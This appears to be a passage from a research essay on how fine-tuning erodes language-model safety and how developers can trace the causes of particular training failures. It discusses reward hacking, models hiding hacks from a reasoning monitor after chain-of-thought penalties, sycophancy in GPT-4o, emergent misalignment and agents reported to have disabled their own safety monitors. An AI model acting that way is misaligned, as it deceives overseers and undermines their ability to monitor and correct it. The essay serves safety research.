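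They also removed the opposing part of the task gradient, which in the example above turns (4, −3) into (4, 0). On data that was 5% to 25% harmful, this cut the average rate of harmful answers from 49.4% to 4.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. But their method also trains the model on a safety loss at every step, so the drop can't be attributed to the removal alone. Also, everyone expects conflict when the data is harmful.

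### How much depends on the settings?

This account is easier to test because researchers can vary the training settings while keeping the model and data the same. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) did so by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through the Alpaca dataset. The rate of highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to between 15.8% and 46.4%, depending on the learning rate and batch size. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that researchers usually run these experiments only once, with fixed settings.

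Kim and colleagues searched for better settings and, on Dolly, reduced Llama-2's attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62%, while its instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, and the instruction-following score fell slightly. The safer models therefore hadn't simply learned much less, although the score measures general ability and not how well a model learned its fine-tuning data, a distinction that can matter. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that suitable settings give similar gains on a new task with little or no forgetting, but that an extra pass through the data didn't fully make up for a low learning rate.

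The data mattered too, so settings can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from a third collection, ORCA, gave an attack success rate of 0.0% and a better instruction score than Dolly did.

Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of the original model. Refusals disappeared at a noise level that reduced general ability only a little. Noise involves no data, so refusals can fail before other abilities do even without data that opposes safety. But the noise was very large. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to each of 7 billion weights moves them a total distance of about 335. Guo and colleagues' shortest runs broke safety in 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, which with an optimiser like Adam could have moved the weights of an 8-billion-weight model by about 112 at most. So fine-tuning probably moves the weights in more damaging directions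 than noise does.

The reason their own remedy works is less clear than they suggest. They keep a running average of the weights and credit its success (2.70% on Dolly) to retaining the original model. At each step, the new average is 25% old average and 75% current weights. After ten steps, the original weights make up about a millionth of the average, so the benefit must come from something else, such as smoothing out the most recent steps.

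Some apparent failures may be measurement errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single character, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved. By the end, when task accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Someone who stopped after one pass would have tried to explain a failure that more training mostly removed.

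### The output-pathway study

Guo and colleagues tested the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with versions given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The versions with extra training refused every request in HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on harmless data with two seeds. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was between 59.6% and 85.7%. For a version of Llama aligned by training on preferences between answers instead, the rate rose from 0% to 67.0%.

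To test the conflict account, they compared random examples with those that scored lowest on two measures of supposed conflict. These are the results for Llama:

| Extra safety training | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful answers | Lowest on Guan and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

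The paper's text says that high-conflict, low-conflict and random examples all broke safety to a comparable degree, but the published table has no column for high conflict. "Comparable" also overstates the similarity, since avoiding examples similar to harmful answers prevented between a seventh and a third of the damage. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they conclude that conflict affects how severe the failure is but isn't necessary for it. A factor that isn't necessary can still make a failure worse, or cause it outright in other runs.

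Even the claim about necessity needs better evidence, because neither measure tests the conflict account well. Guan and colleagues' score doesn't measure conflict. The other measure, similarity to harmful answers alone, had already failed for He and colleagues, whose lowest-scoring examples gave almost the same rate (53.1%). He and colleagues' second score, which picked out examples that left the rate at 3.8%, would have been a much harder test.

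#### Sharpness

Guo and colleagues' own explanation relies on sharpness. For each block of weights, they computed gradients on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and measured how strongly these gradients vary along their main direction. As a control, they did the same with science questions and correct answers. Two findings suggested a narrow pathway near the output:

- The main direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science answers.
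- After fine-tuning on 100 examples, sharpness in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers.

The concentration may partly reflect how similar the refusals are, which GPT-4o wrote, because similar texts have similar gradients. A fair control would pair varied requests with harmless answers that are as repetitive as the refusals.

Lost refusals alone could produce a rise as large as 11.2-fold. In the two-token example, the squared gradient is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.67, the squared gradient grows about elevenfold. The science answers degraded less, with accuracy falling from 90.9% to 77.4%, so their gradients should grow less too. The loss of refusals doesn't obviously explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so that pattern is better evidence for a change near the output than the 11.2-fold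 rise is. Measuring sharpness on answers that each model writes itself would help separate the two explanations.

#### Patching

Next, they patched the safe model's state into the fine-tuned model at the position where the answer begins, one layer at a time. They measured the gap in score between the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliance word. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's gap, and the reverse patch made the safe model score compliance above refusal.

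This result was almost inevitable. As Millière and Buckner explain, the model only has to convert the state after the last layer back into tokens. Replacing that state therefore nearly replaces the output, regardless of which layers fine-tuning damaged. Even if fine-tuning had changed only the first layer, the last-layer patch would still have closed almost the whole gap.

The gradual increase through the earlier layers wasn't inevitable, but it isn't specific to refusal. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) patched a single position in a model instructed to avoid a certain word. Patching the first 18 layers had no effect, and in runs where the model obeyed, the effect rose sharply at the last two layers. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn about the choice of metric in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Guo and colleagues' metric covers only the first word, so it doesn't show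 whether a patched model would go on to write a safe answer.

Swapping weights would be a better test. Researchers could replace the fine-tuned model's last few layers with the safe model's, and separately do the same with an equal number of middle layers. The pathway account predicts that only the first swap would restore most refusals, and that prediction could easily be wrong.

#### Recovery

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues infer that the model still represents what is harmful and has only lost the link between that representation and refusal.

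But Qi and colleagues found that an opening phrase works even in the base version of Llama-2, which has no safety training to recover. The ten-example result would mean more if a model without safety training needed many more examples to learn to refuse. It would also help to test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would also score 0%.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning breaks only the link between a model's internal refusal representations and its output. Its method protects those representations, and it kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA did during fine-tuning on school mathematics. If harmless fine-tuning left the representations intact anyway, protecting them should make little difference, unless the protection also stabilises the output.

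#### Mitigation

Guo and colleagues also trained with LoRA and with ASAM, a method that guides training towards flatter regions of the loss. The ranges cover the three versions of Llama. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. The models scored 63% to 69% on it before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
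|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6–85.7% | 67.6–74.8% | 27.6–30.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1–77.6% | 49.4–68.5% | 31.9–35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4–24.5% | 31.2–58.8% | 63.2–65.3% |

They conclude that both methods protect safety by reducing sharpness near the output, but they don't report the sharpness of any model trained with LoRA or ASAM. We therefore can't tell whether sharpness fell, or whether a drop in sharpness protected the refusals. ASAM flattens the loss on the fine-tuning data, which doesn't necessarily flatten the loss on refusals. LoRA also changes which weights can move and how far, and these runs also used a different learning rate and batch size.

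The settings were probably harsh, since ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless instructions left Llama barely better than guessing on the knowledge test. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, which Kim and colleagues had found to make Llama-2 unsafe early in training. They didn't try a lower rate with ordinary fine-tuning, so harsh settings explain their results about as well as their own account does. The LoRA runs on 5,000 examples are harder to attribute to harsh settings, because safety declined substantially while knowledge hardly did. Those runs show that refusals can be unusually fragile, but not that a pathway in the last layers causes this fragility.

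### Lost safety training or a new persona?

A similar dispute concerns emergent misalignment. On one view, which Giordani holds, narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and older tendencies return. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) likewise treats emergent misalignment as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The alternative is that the model adopts a harmful persona. Kaczér and colleagues state this as a claim about training, in which a bad persona is the best way to lower the loss on the fine-tuning data. The two views differ on several observations:

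| Observation | Erosion predicts | Persona predicts | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model without safety training | Little new misalignment | As much as usual | As much as usual in one GPT-4o model |
| Scores on individual questions | Close to the pretrained model's | No close match needed | Correlation of about 0.3 |
| Refusal of openly harmful requests | Declines | May survive | Mixed |
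| Bad code that the user asked for | Misalignment, if learning bad code is enough | Little misalignment | Almost none in ordinary conversation |
| Extra data that prevents the failure | Reminders of safety training | Anything a bad persona would predict poorly | Not yet separated |

The most telling result comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as its answers to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained models did. Erosion of refusal training can't explain this, because the model had none, but its other training as a helpful assistant could have eroded. Zhang and colleagues mention work that found apparent emergent misalignment even in a pretrained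 model, which would be even harder to explain by erosion.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether misaligned models resemble the pretrained model. Across 1,414 everyday questions, the harmlessness scores of misaligned and pretrained models had an average correlation of 0.30, so one set of scores accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. This may overstate the resemblance, because some questions get worse answers from any model. The correlation between the pretrained model and the original aligned model would show how much correlation to expect without misalignment.

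Betley and colleagues found that their misaligned models typically still refuse harmful requests, but Kaczér and colleagues say that such models often fail to refuse them. The difference may come from the training data, so each could be right about different datasets.

Betley and colleagues' educational dataset contains the same bad code, which is evidence against any simple version of the erosion explanation, though Giordani can reply that the different requests push the weights in different directions. To prevent misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues added training examples that aligned models predict well and misaligned ones predict poorly. Many of these examples were refusals, which should help under either explanation. Using examples unrelated to safety training would distinguish the two explanations.

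The evidence favours the persona view, but the two views may partly describe the same change. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a shift towards a toxic persona could mean that the model gives more probability to bad text it learned in pretraining. The dispute won't be entirely about facts until supporters of each view say what they expect in the helpful-only model.

### What makes a test discriminating?

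A result favours one account over another to the extent that the first made it more probable. To update the odds in favour of the first account, we multiply them by the probability of the result under that account divided by its probability under the other. If both give a 99% chance that patching the last layer restores the output, success leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose instead that the pathway account gives an 80% chance that refusals survive when the last layers are frozen, and the settings account gives 20%. Survival would then multiply the odds in favour of the pathway account by four, and failure would divide them by four.

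Researchers need to fix these predictions before they see the results, including how they will measure conflict, which layers count as "last" and which requests they will use. The choice of requests alone can change the conclusion. After 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues' most heavily safety-trained Llama looked far less safe than the released model on HEx-PHI, where it complied with 59.6% of requests compared with 6.2%. On StrongREJECT it looked about as safe, resisting 47.0% of requests compared with 44.8% for the released model.

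A good experiment on the dispute over harmless data would train every model to the same accuracy on a task with checkable answers. It would compare high and low learning rates on data that He and colleagues' second score ranks high and on data it ranks low. At the high learning rate, some runs would freeze the last four layers and others would freeze four middle layers, with enough seeds to detect the predicted differences. Supporters of the pathway account might predict an attack success rate below 10% with the last layers frozen and above 50% with the middle layers frozen. If the rate were about 30% in both cases, they would have to give up the claim that the last layers are special.

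## Can the cause of one particular failure be established after the fact?

Even if that experiment gave a clear answer, it would only explain how harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals. A developer whose deployed model has started to misbehave wants to know what went wrong in that model's training. Philosophers distinguish type causation, which concerns what tends to happen, from actual causation, which concerns what happened in one case. Smoking causes lung cancer, but it may not have caused the lung cancer of a particular smoker who also worked with asbestos.

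Failure rates can limit the range of probabilities that a suspected cause was responsible for a particular failure. Suppose researchers train models with 100 seeds, once with a suspect dataset and once without it. Thirty models fail with the dataset and 10 fail without it. At most 10 of the 30 would have failed anyway, so the dataset made the difference for at least 20 of them. It may have made the difference for all 30, because the 10 failures without the dataset could have come from other seeds. So if all we know about a failed model is that it's one of the 30, the probability that the dataset was responsible is between two thirds and one.

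Unlike doctors, who can't rerun a patient's life without cigarettes, developers can try to narrow this range by rerunning a model's training without the dataset, if they have kept what they need to do so.

### Two ways to rerun training

"Would this model have misbehaved without this data?" can refer to the average over many models retrained without the data, with new seeds and data orders, or to the actual run with only that data removed. Biderman and colleagues distinguish these two questions in data attribution.

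A model with one weight, w, shows how the answers can differ. The weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's value, which is 0 for good examples and 1 for bad ones. The model misbehaves if w ends above 0.4. There are two good examples and two identical bad ones, A and B. In the actual run, the order was good, A, good, B, so w stayed at 0, then moved to 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0.625, and the model misbehaved.

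| | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual order | w = 0.625, misbehaves | w = 0.5, misbehaves | w = 0.25, behaves |
| All orders equally likely | 50% misbehave | 33% misbehave | 33% misbehave |

On average, A and B are equally dangerous. In the actual run, only B made a difference, because training had mostly undone A's effect by the end. The average is the right guide for deciding what to filter out of the next run, whose order nobody knows yet, but not for finding what broke this model. The usual influence scores don't help either, because they use gradients from the finished model, which are the same for A and B.

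If the order had been good, good, A, B, removing either bad example would have left w at 0.5, and the model would still have misbehaved. Someone who tested the bad examples one at a time would conclude that neither caused the misbehavior, as can happen when ablating redundant components.

Removing one example while keeping the rest of the actual run fixed is also tricky. Deleting it moves every later example forward and so changes the batches. Replacing it with a neutral example keeps the other examples in their original batches, but the model will learn from the replacement. Leaving the example in place and multiplying its loss by zero is probably the cleanest option. Later gradients will still change, as they should, because the model's weights will be different.

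In a large run, small rounding differences between machines can also grow until an exact replay produces a different model. Researchers therefore need to replay the unaltered run a few times as a control. If nine in ten unaltered replays fail and only one in ten fails without the suspect data, the data very probably caused the difference. If only half of the unaltered replays fail, chance contributed to the original failure, and the data can't fully explain it.

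### Google's accidental experiment

In a few cases, laboratories have published enough about their own training for outsiders to judge a causal claim. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one such case at Google, a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, and developers read what reasoning models write as they think partly to catch it.

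According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent between the start and end of the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80, a drop of only 10% compared with the 61% drop in hacking terms. The model must have written less about each hack or stopped discussing hacks it didn't carry out. The second possibility matters for monitoring, because discussion of rejected hacks is useful information too.

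All of these figures compare the model with earlier versions of itself, and much besides the effect of one penalty changes during training. Google has better evidence from a comparable run after it had removed the reasoning from view, in which talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone reduces such talk, and Google takes it as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning was responsible.

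This is quite a good experiment, partly because it was an accident. The penalty wasn't a response to this model already hiding its hacks, so a common cause is less of a worry than when engineers step in to fix a run that looks bad. But there was only one run with the penalty and one without, and the run without it came after the fix, so any other change Google made in between could have contributed to the difference.

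The comparison is about how much the model talked, so it supports the claim that the penalty made the model talk less about hacking. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking. That rise could have happened anyway, since reinforcement learning encourages whatever earns a high score. If hacking rose by a similar amount in the comparison run, the penalty hid the hacks without adding to them.

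Google analysed a small run that wasn't part of any production model to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. The result is therefore about a type of failure, and failures of that type may not all be alike. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier experiments gave inconsistent results on whether reinforcement learning damages the monitoring of written reasoning.

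### Rolling back GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to a single cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed it to a combination of changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem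 worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The earlier version gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but withdrawing the whole update can't show which part. Suppose the model becomes sycophantic when its total pull towards agreement is above 1. If the ratings add 0.6 and memory and fresher data add 0.3 each, the total is 1.2, and leaving out any one of the three would have prevented the failure. If the ratings add 1.2 and the others add nothing, only leaving out the ratings would have prevented it. Withdrawing all three removes the sycophancy in both cases, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

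To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different change each time. It reported no such runs and called its account an "early assessment", which seems right. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually. This doesn't show that the combination caused the failure, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, and a change that made the model sycophantic by itself could have looked beneficial too. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept the models from those tests, it could have run a new sycophancy test on each one without retraining.

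### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gave a much more detailed diagnosis, though of a harmless quirk, the models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

The investigators' first clue was that goblins appeared mostly in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, so some of the difference could have come from the instructions and not from training.

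They then compared answers that the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks produce both goblins and high scores. But answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which could raise their scores. An easy further test would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again.

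This explained goblins in the Nerdy personality but not elsewhere, since the reward applied only to that personality. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from answers given with the instructions to answers given without them. It also found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and described a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training data that strengthen the habit.

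We would expect parallel growth if the habit spread, but also if some other reward favoured creatures everywhere. Restarting training from a checkpoint before the personality training, with the Nerdy reward switched off, would distinguish these explanations. If goblins still became more common in ordinary answers, the Nerdy reward couldn't be the whole explanation.

The behavior of later models doesn't establish the cause. Goblin mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that removed the responses that contained most of them. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the loop through training data. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Making both changes is sensible engineering, but if goblin mentions disappear from the next model, nobody will know which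 change removed them.

I still find this the more convincing of OpenAI's two diagnoses, because each step could have come out differently. Mentions of goblins could have been spread evenly across personalities, or the Nerdy reward could have scored responses the same with or without them.

Laboratories don't always have an explanation for a failure. In October 2026, after reporting that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems for monitoring them, OpenAI said, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior" (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026).

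### From a small model to a deployed one

Retraining a deployed model is often too expensive, so researchers study the failure in a small model, or build a model that has it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* takes the second approach, using a dataset of 8,993 tasks that vary in how harmful the available hack is and in whether anyone is overseeing the model. Fine-tuning a model to hack where the harm was minor made it hack much more where the harm was serious.

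A result like this shows that minor hacks can lead to serious ones. This could explain why a deployed model hacks in serious ways, but confirming that explanation requires evidence from the model's own training.

The developer would need to know whether that training rewarded minor hacks and, if so, how often. The frequency matters because a purpose-built model is usually trained on a high proportion of hacks, and in OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment, models gave no misaligned answers when only a small share of the training examples was bad. The kind of training matters too, because imitating hacks that someone else wrote may teach a model something different from discovering them through trial and error.

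Researchers can also check the intermediate steps. If minor hacks cause serious ones by strengthening some internal state, that state should also have grown stronger in the deployed model before the serious hacks appeared. But internal states are hard to match across models. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only their random starting point differs, so researchers would have to identify the state by what it does. Biderman and colleagues also cite work on circuits that found consistent high-level mechanisms across checkpoints and model sizes, which is encouraging for explanations that don't depend on particular neurons.

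A further problem is that results from a model of one size may not hold at another. Developers can predict a large model's pretraining loss fairly well from smaller models, and researchers have done the same for some benchmarks. Safety failures have been less predictable, since both the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and the effect of LoRA rank on it appeared in some models but not in others. A trend across several sizes from one model family is therefore much stronger evidence than a result at one size, and a correct prediction about the deployed model, made before anyone checked its behavior, is stronger still.

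A checkpoint from the deployed model's own training may be a better stand-in than any small model, because it already has the right size, architecture and history. For memorisation of training data, Biderman and colleagues report that intermediate checkpoints predicted the final result better than smaller, fully trained models. A developer can start from a checkpoint that precedes the suspect data, train two short branches, with and without the data, and see whether they begin to separate. If the data came in the last tenth of the run, even a complete replay from that checkpoint takes only a tenth of the compute of retraining.

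### What to keep

Such a replay depends on decisions developers make before anything goes wrong. With Adam, they need to save the optimizer's two running averages as well as the weights. If these averages restart at zero, the replay begins with an oversized step that the original run didn't take at that point.

A checkpoint that stores the weights and the optimizer's two running averages at 32-bit precision takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. A hundred such checkpoints take up less than 10 terabytes, and storing them costs little compared with the training itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint would take 12 terabytes, so a developer might keep fewer and save them just before introducing new data or a new reward.

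The seed and the exact order of the data are much smaller and just as necessary. In the example with A and B, someone who had the data but not its order could only have said that either bad example might have been responsible. The seed alone may not be enough to recover the order if the shuffling code has since changed, so it's safer to save the order itself.

Checkpoints have an advantage over any list of measurements because researchers can later test them for things nobody thought to measure during training. OpenAI could write a sycophancy test in May and run it on a checkpoint from March. Measurements still help researchers find where to look if they're detailed enough. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that a smooth average loss can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which show up only when researchers break the loss down by type of example.

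A change log should record what changed, when, and what else changed at the same time. For GPT-4o, it would have included the weight of each reward signal before and after the update. For the goblins, it would have included which earlier models wrote the fine-tuning data, since a cause can lie in the training of a model that is no longer in use.

A model's written reasoning is also a record, and training can make it unreliable. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes this point about accidents at Anthropic similar to the one at Google. If a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, investigators may see it misbehave and wrongly conclude that it didn't intend to. Redwood adds that when developers use such a model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model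 may partly inherit the habit. An investigator who relies on a model's reasoning therefore has to know whether training ever penalised the reasoning of that model or of any model whose output it learned from.
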